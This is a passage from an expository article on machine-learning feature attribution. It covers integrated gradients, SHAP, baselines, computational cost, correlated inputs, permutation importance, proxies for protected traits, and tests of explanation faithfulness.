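Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a rule for models that have gradients. Instead of switching inputs from the baseline to the case one at a time, they move all the inputs together along a straight line and add up the slopes on the way. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the case, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. In words, it is the distance that the input moves, multiplied by its average slope along the line.

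In the saturated example with baseline (0, 0), both inputs equal α at each point on the line, so their sum is 2α and reaches the cap of 1 halfway along. The output's slope with respect to each input is 1 before that point and 0 after it, which averages to 1/2. Each input changes by 1, so each gets 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. The ordinary gradient gives each input 0 because it uses only the slope at the end of the line.

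A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The exact attributions are additive, so if the computed ones aren't, the analyst should use more points.

Integrated gradients also give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, however their layers are arranged. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to gradients, does not guarantee this because it passes credit back through the layers one by one.

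*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes SHAP and integrated gradients as paths from a baseline to the case being explained. SHAP reveals the inputs in jumps and averages over the possible orders, while integrated gradients follow one continuous path. The choice of path can affect the ranking. Suppose a lender's limit on a loan is the smaller of two amounts, x1 based on income and x2 based on collateral. For one applicant, x1 is 1 and x2 is 3, and the baseline is (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values, x1 is always the smaller amount, so integrated gradients give income 1 and collateral 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because raising either amount alone from the baseline leaves the limit at 0.

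Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example without the loan, call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective". The better answer might depend on the applicant's purpose. An applicant who wants a larger loan needs to know that income is holding the limit down, which integrated gradients show. But a 0 for collateral would mislead someone who wants to know what the loan depends on, because the limit without any collateral is zero.

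### How the baseline changes the ranking

Both rules depend on a baseline, so their rankings can change with it, as the ranking for the lender's applicant did. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product x1 × x2 at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets 1/2. With (1, 0), x1 is already at its final value, so x2 gets 1 and x1 gets 0. With (0, 1), x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

The first factor in the formula for integrated gradients is xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so an input that equals its baseline value gets 0, however much the model relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because it contains no objects. Every black pixel in a photograph then gets 0, even if the network recognises an animal by its black fur. Conversely, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a variable may look important just because its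 value is the furthest from the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline that gives an output close to zero and contains no signal. A low output isn't enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly to make its score for "elephant" zero, but attributions measured from that photograph might reflect the alteration as well as the elephant. For text, they replace each word with a vector of zeros, which is not a valid input but works well in practice. Loan applications have no obvious equivalent of a black image, because an applicant with no income and an age of zero isn't neutral.

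Researchers have tried to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a method called expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. Averaging reduces the effect of any single odd baseline, but the analyst still has to choose the population to draw from, such as all applicants or only the approved ones. *FRInGe* instead defines the baseline as the point where the model's output is most uncertain between the possible answers.

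### The cost of exact values

With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and the Shapley formula uses v(S) for every one. If each v(S) is an average over 100 background records, explaining one case takes about 105 million runs of the model, and each additional input doubles that number.

No method is likely to avoid this growth in the worst case for neural networks in general, because computing their exact SHAP values is #P-hard. A #P problem involves counting solutions, which *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) notes is generally regarded as significantly harder than the NP problem of deciding whether one exists.

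If a network's inputs are all yes or no, its output is 0 or 1, and every combination of inputs is equally likely, then its average output is the share of combinations that produce a 1. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus this average. Anyone who could compute them quickly could therefore work out the average and, from it, the number of combinations that produce a 1. That counting problem is #P-hard for networks, so computing SHAP values is at least as hard.

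Some other models have a structure that makes the calculation fast, depending on how v is defined. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with the baseline or marginal definition, exact values take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. This means the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size instead of doubling with each new input. With the conditional definition, the calculation is NP-hard for the same models if the averages come from an ordinary dataset.

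Shapley attributions are hard to compute for neural networks and for ensembles in which the trees vote for a class, even with a single baseline. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, Shapley's fourth condition lets the analyst explain each tree separately and add the attributions. This doesn't work for voting, because the output depends on which class has a majority, so the attributions for separate trees don't add up to those for the ensemble.

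TreeSHAP is the standard algorithm for tree ensembles that sum their trees' outputs. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, the product is 230,400, whether the data have 20 inputs or 200. Lenders and others who use these ensembles can therefore compute exact Shapley values for a specific choice of the value function v, without sampling subsets of inputs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other model classes, including Gaussian processes, product-kernel models and graph neural networks.

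Exact SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a model with a simple form. Neural additive models calculate a separate function of each input and add up the results, so they have no interactions. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that computing exact SHAP values for them is #P-complete if the inputs are continuous, because even the average of one such function can be hard to compute. The difficulty disappears with a finite set of background records, since each input's attribution is then its function's value for this case minus that function's average over the records.

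Progress is also possible on particular networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) begin with all the subsets of inputs in one group and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the model's output across the group. They then split the group according to whether the subsets contain a particular input, calculate new bounds, and keep splitting. These give bounds on every SHAP value. If an input's contribution is constant or linear across a group, the bounds can meet without the method examining each subset.

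They compared this with plain enumeration on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Enumeration was faster for up to 2²⁰ subsets. On the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, it took a median of 9 seconds per case, and their method took 20 seconds. Enumeration ran out of memory on anything larger. Their method found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets in about five minutes. On a dataset with 60 inputs, it found no exact values, but it estimated each one to within 10 per cent of the network's output in 13 seconds. It also took 34 seconds to find exact values for a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, which has more than 10¹⁹ subsets. This was possible because many of the subsets produced the same output.

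The method failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, so the number of inputs alone does not predict how long the method will take. A single run of KernelSHAP is still much faster, but it doesn't indicate how far off its estimates are.

### A decisive input that scores zero

João Marques-Silva and colleagues have argued since 2023 that SHAP values can mislead even when they are calculated exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs whose four combinations are equally likely.

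| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, where the output is 1. When x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x2.

To get the SHAP values, first work out v for each set of known inputs:

- With neither known, v is the average of all four outputs, 3/4.
- With x1 = 1 known, v is 1.
- With x2 = 1 known, v is the average of 3/2 and 1, which is 5/4.
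- With both known, v is 1.

x1 raises v by 1/4 (from 3/4 to 1) if it comes first and lowers v by 1/4 (from 5/4 to 1) if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. x2 raises v by 1/2 (from 3/4 to 5/4) if it comes first and doesn't change v if it comes second, so its average contribution is 1/4. x1 therefore scores lower than x2, even though x1 fixes the output and x2 can't change it.

The gap can be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) replaces −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. Then x1 always scores 0 and x2 scores α, which can be any number except 0. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same problem, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output or on binary inputs.

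There is a good defence of SHAP here, which is that it answers a different question. Lundberg and Lee present SHAP values as an account of how to get from the average prediction to this one, and they do that correctly in the example. The average output is 3/4 and the actual one is 1, so there is a difference of 1/4 to explain. The inputs are independent, so the SHAP values are the averages of the Shapley values for the four possible baselines:

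| Baseline | Baseline output | Difference to explain | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Having x1 = 1 helped to raise the output compared with (0, 0) and lowered it by the same amount compared with (0, 1), so the two effects cancel out to give the 0. The 1/4 for x2 comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), where x2 would have made a large difference if x1 had stayed at 0.

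This defence answers the charge that the numbers are wrong, but many people read a score of 0 as "this input did not matter". Létoffé and colleagues trace that reading to the early papers on Shapley values for predictions, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. An applicant who read the scores that way to find out which fact settled the decision would get the wrong answer. The lender example in the first section showed that you can't tell from contributions of 1 and 3 which input was enough for approval. The problem is worse in this example, because the only input that is enough has a contribution of 0.

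### Corrected scores and what they cost

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) attributes the problem to the choice of game, not to Shapley values. It proposes a new game based on logic-based explanation, which looks for sets of inputs that guarantee the output. In this game, v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S at their current values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values of this game are the corrected SHAP scores.

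In the example, {x1} and {x1, x2} are enough, while {x2} and the empty set are not. So x1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second and gets a score of 1, while x2 never adds anything and gets a score of 0.

Unlike ordinary SHAP values, the new scores are guaranteed to give an input 0 only if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of inputs that is enough to fix the output but would stop being enough if it lost any member. The game also works when the outputs are categories. Ordinary SHAP averages outputs, so class labels such as "invoice" and "form" must first be turned into numbers or probabilities.

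However, the scores no longer measure how much each input contributes. In the lender's formula, 2a + b, both inputs are needed to determine the exact score, so each gets 1/2, although a contributed 1 to the applicant's score and b contributed 3. An analyst can ignore small differences in the output, but then has to choose the cutoff.

The corrected scores are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing them exactly, and the fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP values do not work for them. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores from random orders of the inputs. For complex models, it is also hard to check whether a set of inputs determines the output in every possible case, so nuSHAP can check a sample of cases instead. A set then counts as sufficient if every sampled case with the same values for those inputs has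 the same output.

With this shortcut, an input can easily count as sufficient by accident. If no other applicant in the sample has an income of exactly €31,412, then income alone counts as sufficient, because no other case can contradict it. Marques-Silva and colleagues treat nearby values of such inputs as equal, so the explanation depends on how near the values have to be.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top five inputs. The average score was 0.84 for a decision tree on measurements of iris flowers and 0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which fits the digits result much better than the iris result. They also want researchers to reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP.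 The comparison gives some reason to reassess findings that treat a SHAP ranking as showing which inputs fixed an output. It is weak evidence against SHAP as a measure of contribution, because the two tools measure different things and should be expected to rank the inputs differently.

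## Inputs that carry the same information

Lenders often record both an applicant's income and their debt ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments. A rise in income lowers the ratio unless debt payments rise too, so the two inputs carry some of the same information about repayment. A method that ranks inputs has to credit this shared information to one of them, both or neither. Common methods differ in how they do this, so the ranking depends on which one the analyst uses.

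### Shuffling a column and retraining without it

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, needs a trained model and some records with known outcomes. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one column so that each applicant has somebody else's income, and measures the error again. The score is the increase:

importance of input j = average of L(y, f(x with input j shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x))

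Here y is the true outcome and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The model stays the same throughout, so the method is quick.

Leave-one-out importance is the loss of accuracy described in the first section, measured by retraining the model without the input. The retrained model can make up for the missing input by using others that carry the same information.

Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2 + x3 plus noise, and a model has learned this formula exactly. Each input has a variance of 1. Inputs x1 and x2 are near-copies, with a correlation of 0.95, and x3 is independent of both. The table gives the change in mean squared error under four measures. "Used alone", one of the measures that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define, is the improvement from having only that input. The Shapley values divide the full model's improvement among the inputs.

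| Input | Used alone | Shuffled | Removed, model retrained | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3.80 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| x2 | 3.80 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| x3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 as a pair | 3.90 | 7.80 | 3.90 | 3.90 |

x1 and x2 come first if each input is used alone, all three tie if the analyst shuffles, and x3 comes first if the analyst retrains. None of these numbers is a mistake. The 0.10 is 1 − 0.95², the part of x1's variance that x2 can't predict, and it is all that the retrained model loses. If x1 and x2 were exact copies, leave-one-out would give both of them 0. An analyst who then deleted every input with a score of 0 would delete the pair and lose most of the model's accuracy.

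In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) derive formulas that show the same pattern for linear models. The permutation score depends only on an input's coefficient and variance, while the leave-one-out score also shrinks towards zero as the inputs overlap more. They call the permutation score a measure of predictive sensitivity and the leave-one-out score a measure of model necessity, and they don't argue for either.

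Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt that Shapley values solve the problem of overlapping inputs. Some statisticians have recommended these values because they share the credit among such inputs. If the outcome depends on one input with coefficient β and variance 1, and that input is one of d identical columns, each column gets a Shapley value of β²/d. With 100 columns, the input that determines the outcome gets 1 per cent of the credit, the same as each of the 99 that have no role in the formula.

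### Cases that cannot occur

Shuffling has another problem, which does not appear in the example because its model is exactly right everywhere. If a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men, as Hooker and Mentch point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019). The training data contain no such records, so the model's predictions for them depend on how that type of model happens to extrapolate.

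Hooker and Mentch measured the effect by simulating data with ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10. All the inputs were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. For each setting they generated 2,000 records, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. They averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

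With a correlation of 0, all three models ranked the inputs in the order of their weights. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same weight, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear model kept the correct order. In further runs with other sample sizes, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. (Hooker and Mentch published a later version with Zhou in 2021.)

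They traced the error with a simpler case, in which the outcome is x1 plus noise and x2 is correlated with x1 but has no effect. The real records lie close to a diagonal line, where both inputs are low or both are high. Shuffling x2 creates records with a high x1 and a low x2, far from any training data. For these records, each tree in the forest predicts an average from one end of the diagonal or the other, and for some trees it is the wrong end. The forest's prediction therefore changes when x2 changes, and x2 gets a high score. With neural networks, predictions away from the data vary widely from one trained network to the next, and this variation also looks like importance.

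The score for x2 is faithful in a narrow sense, since the forest's output does depend on x2 in the empty corner. But no applicant or patient is in that corner, so the score is of little use for explaining the predictions people receive.

Trees also favour correlated inputs because they split the data on one input at a time. If x1 and x2 each have a coefficient of 2 and nearly always agree, either one alone predicts almost as well as an input with a coefficient of 4, so trees tend to choose these inputs early, as Bladen and colleagues explain. Boosted trees, which are trained one after another, can concentrate the credit on a single member of a correlated group, according to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026).

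Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input simulation but used a different standard for the true ranking. Hooker and Mentch had used the weights, which rank x1 equal to x3. Borgonovo and colleagues instead calculated how much the error would rise if x1 took new values that were plausible given the other inputs. By this standard, the importance of x1 is 0.167 when the inputs are independent and 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9. The lower figure puts x1 below x7, which has an importance of 0.044 but only half the weight. Both teams find that shuffling overrates x1 and x2 in a random forest, but they disagree about how the two inputs should rank.

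SHAP has the same weakness when it fills in missing inputs from unrelated records. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to house prices in Boston and explained its prediction of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars) for one house. The property tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. The software calculated this value by combining the house's own data with values from other houses, and for one combination the model predicted a price of −1,000. The model was accurate on real houses, explaining about 92 per cent of the variation in the test data. Extrapolation had little effect on a random forest trained on the same data.

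### An input and its exact copy

The marginal definition from the previous section fills in missing inputs without regard to the known inputs, while the conditional definition uses only values that occur together with those inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show the difference with a very small model in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

The model is f = x1. The data includes a second input, x2, which the model ignores. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. In the case to explain, both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two inputs.

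| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only in the third row. The marginal definition treats x1 as independent of x2, so x1 is still 0 half the time and the expected output stays at 1/2. Under the conditional definition, x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so the expected output is 1.

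The Shapley value averages what each input adds over the two orders. With the marginal definition, x1 adds 1/2 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. With the conditional definition, whichever input comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1/4, or half of the credit.

If the model is instead f = 10x1 − 9x2, its output is the same as before on every record that can occur, because x1 and x2 are always equal. The conditional attributions are still 1/4 each. The marginal ones are 10 × (1 − 1/2) = 5 for x1 and −9 × (1 − 1/2) = −4.5 for x2. They add up to 1/2, as they should, but each is far larger in magnitude than the difference they explain. Something similar may have happened with the Boston houses, where SHAP values were as high as 448 for the tax rate and as low as about −400 for access to highways.

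### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the marginal definition is the right one. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number entered into the program. The facts behind x1 and x2 may be causally linked, but the only causes of the program's output are the numbers entered, and anyone can change one number without changing the others. Changing the number entered for x2 has no effect on f = x1, so x2 should get no credit. SHAP's developers adopted the marginal definition as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider it correct, and they think researchers who tried to bring SHAP closer to the conditional definition were making it worse.

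The best argument for the conditional definition is that it never requires running the model on an impossible case. The models x1 and 10x1 − 9x2 give the same output for every real person, so it is hard to see why someone who receives the same decision from both should get such different explanations. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that some models contain inputs calculated from others, such as the product of x1 and x2. Changing x1 without updating the product almost always creates an impossible record. Someone who wants to hide discrimination can exploit the use of such records. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

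Kumar and colleagues nevertheless call the choice a "catch-22", because conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst lists. Under the lender's formula from the first section, 2a + b, a contributed 1 and b contributed 3 for the applicant. If a and b are independent and the dataset holds b in four identical columns, the conditional definition gives each of those columns 3/4. Now a ranks first, even though the extra columns add no information.

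In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they offer an experiment in support of each option. In one, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of the top inputs with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the marginal ranking.

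This result was almost inevitable. The marginal attributions of a linear model are the contributions described in the first section, so each one is exactly how much the score (here, the log odds of default) changes when the input moves to its average. The experiment does illustrate a use for marginal attributions, but it assumes that applicants can change one fact and keep the rest, which isn't true of income and debt ratio.

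The other experiment used real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The gene it keeps may not be the one that affects the response. Conditional values give the dropped genes some credit, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

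Using a different model, however, worked about as well as calculating conditional values. Elastic net, a form of regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs, recovered more true genes than the lasso when both had marginal explanations. It took seconds to fit, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the world can therefore often get the benefits of the conditional definition by training a more suitable model. A refused applicant or an auditor needs to know what one particular program does, so the marginal definition is the better starting point for them, provided that somebody checks how far its artificial cases are from real ones.

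### Stand-ins for a protected trait

A lender may leave ethnicity out of its model and still use a proxy, an input that reveals ethnicity, such as the applicant's district. In the example above, let x1 be living in a certain district and x2 be belonging to an ethnic group, and suppose that the people living in the district are exactly the members of the group. The model f = x1 uses only the district.

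A marginal audit gives ethnicity a score of 0, as it does for any trait that the model leaves out. A conditional audit gives ethnicity 1/4 if it lists both columns and 1/2 if it lists only ethnicity. The lender's decisions are identical in all three audits. Retraining the model without ethnicity, as leave-one-out does, wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the lender had used both columns, leave-one-out would give ethnicity no importance, because the district can replace it. Deleting the ethnicity column would therefore not change who gets a loan.

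Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect this kind of hidden reliance. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but the conditional method assigned it credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs.

The same result shows why such a score is weak evidence of a proxy. Wherever men and women earn different amounts, sex will tend to get some conditional credit in a model that uses income, whether the lender chose income to sort applicants by sex or because it predicts repayment. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. Another approach, which Kumar and colleagues take from Adler and colleagues, is to try to predict the trait from the other inputs. An auditor could then use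 marginal attributions to see how heavily the model relies on the inputs that predict it best. All of these checks except the marginal attributions need records of the protected trait, which lenders that avoid collecting it won't have. None of the checks settles whether relying on a proxy is unlawful.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to treat overlapping inputs as one, by shuffling or removing the whole group. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) lists this as leave-one-group-out importance. In the first table, this method gives the pair an importance of 3.90, compared with 1 for x3. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove pairs of inputs and retrain the model, because nobody can calculate a pair's joint importance from separate scores. But the analyst has to know which inputs belong together, and the result doesn't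 rank the inputs within a group.

Conditional permutation replaces an input with values that are plausible given the others, so a shuffled record shouldn't contain a pregnant man. In Borgonovo and colleagues' version, the analyst converts every input to a bell-shaped scale, predicts one input from the rest, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts back. For the linear regression on Boston houses, this cut the importance of one zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72. The new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula, a particular model of how inputs vary together, fits the data. *xplainfi* (2026) describes software for these methods that can generate the values in several other ways, including with decision trees. Every version needs a good model of each input given the others. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that this model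 can be simpler than the main one, which leave-one-out has to retrain for every input.

Conditional permutation removes the impossible cases, but it can rate two important inputs as nearly worthless when they are near-copies, because it estimates the same quantity as deleting the input and refitting (*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, 2025). Verdinelli and Wasserman correct for this by dividing the leave-one-out score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. For x1 in the first table, that is 0.0975 / 0.0975 = 1, the square of its coefficient. They warn that removing the effect of correlation more completely is a "Faustian bargain", because the estimates then depend on regions with little data. With exact copies, the division becomes 0/0. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls estimating the importance of one input among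 perfectly correlated ones "an impossible inferential task", and more data of the same kind would not help.

The accumulated local effects method changes an input in small steps. The analyst divides the input's range into narrow intervals and takes the records in each one. For each record, they move the input from the bottom of its interval to the top, keep the other inputs fixed and measure the change in the prediction. They average these changes within each interval and add up the averages to get a curve of the input's effect. The altered records stay close to real ones, but the analyst has to choose the width of the intervals. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two importance scores built on this method in the ten-input simulation. One ranked the inputs wrongly by their standard, and the other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, as if there were no correlation. Small steps don't help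 with exact copies either, since any change to x1 alone makes it differ from x2. For 10x1 − 9x2, the method would still find a slope of 10 for x1.

Causal assumptions can settle how to divide the shared credit. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the copy example with the conditional definition, the input that comes first gets the whole 1/2. If the analyst assumes that ethnicity influences where people live, ethnicity gets all the credit and the district gets none. If the analyst assumes the opposite direction, the scores swap. The proposal allows for incomplete causal knowledge. But the analyst can't learn the direction from the data in this example, because both directions would produce the same records.

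## Testing whether a ranking is true to the model

Most of the models in the earlier examples were short formulas, so anyone could check an attribution by hand. Nobody can do that for a network with millions of weights, and there is usually no list of correct attributions to compare with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what was important to the model would have no need to estimate it. (This is Sara Hooker. Giles Hooker wrote the work on shuffling with Mentch.)

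Researchers therefore test rankings indirectly. They compare methods with each other, remove the top-ranked inputs, scramble the model's weights, or build a model for which they know the correct ranking. A bad ranking can score well on any of these tests.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) were the first to systematically measure disagreement between methods, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. Instead, they compared which inputs came top, in what order and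 with which sign. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) on four datasets, with eight predictive models. For a neural network that rates criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that one method's order tended to reverse the other's. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 places. On images, agreement depended on what the methods ranked. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on superpixels, while integrated gradients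 and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is in error. On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, which can differ even for the lender's formula. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a way of altering cases. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output and rank the same units.

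Few practitioners seem to have a procedure like this. Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Another option is to train the model so that the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* by adding a training penalty for differences between gradients and integrated gradients. On Californian housing data, the share of input pairs that the two methods ordered the same way rose from 87 to 96 per cent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not cover, it rose from 56 to 79 per cent. The models lost some accuracy but still beat a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the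 network more nearly linear, and they accept that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable. Agreement on a model trained this way also can't show which method was right about the original network.

Different methods can agree on a misleading ranking. In the saturated example, the gradient and removing one input at a time both score each input 0, although the two inputs together produce the whole output. Agreement also doesn't rule out deception, because a developer can build a model to hide a variable from its explanations.

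### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests of faithfulness remove inputs in ranked order and record how the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined two such tests for images in *RISE*. They did not want to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what a person would look at, because a network might recognise a car by the road beneath it.

In the deletion test, the analyst replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the predicted probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. A faithful ranking should make the probability drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests are still widely used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion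 area from the insertion area to get a single score, and optimises rankings for these areas directly.

The test results depend on what "removing" an input means. The lender's applicant had a = 0.5 and b = 3, for a score of 4. If removal sets an input to 0, removing b first takes the score from 4 to 1 and then to 0, while removing a first takes it from 4 to 3 and then to 0. The score drops faster with b first, so the ranking by contribution does better. If removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the score moves by an average of 1 for a and 0.5 for b, so the ranking by slope does better if the test is based on the largest change.

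*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for linear models. If the analyst replaces the removed inputs with zeros, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. If the analyst adds uniform noise instead, the best methods are gradients and SmoothGrad. The paper also compares more than 15 methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs. The fillings included noise, average colours and shuffled pixels, and the choice of filling greatly changed the order of the methods in the deletion test. A researcher could therefore pick a filling that makes a favourite method look best.

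The insertion test ranks the methods more consistently, but its starting image is unlike any photograph. Picard and colleagues found that methods earn 80 per cent of their insertion score while the images are still far from realistic. The test therefore largely measures how quickly a ranking produces something the network can recognise. Petsiuk and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, in which the network may identify a balloon if the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain background.

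These weaknesses can let a poor ranking score well. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion score directly and reports that black images with no content can produce high confidence. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a plainly incorrect map that outscores leading methods on existing tests.

A better filling would help, but Picard and colleagues found that current fillings that remove more information also make the images less realistic. With most fillings, the network still predicted a class confidently when the filling replaced the whole image. The researchers propose generating a filling for each network, one that produces no activity in that network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

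### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar photographs. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still in the photographs, so the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on any like them.

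Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
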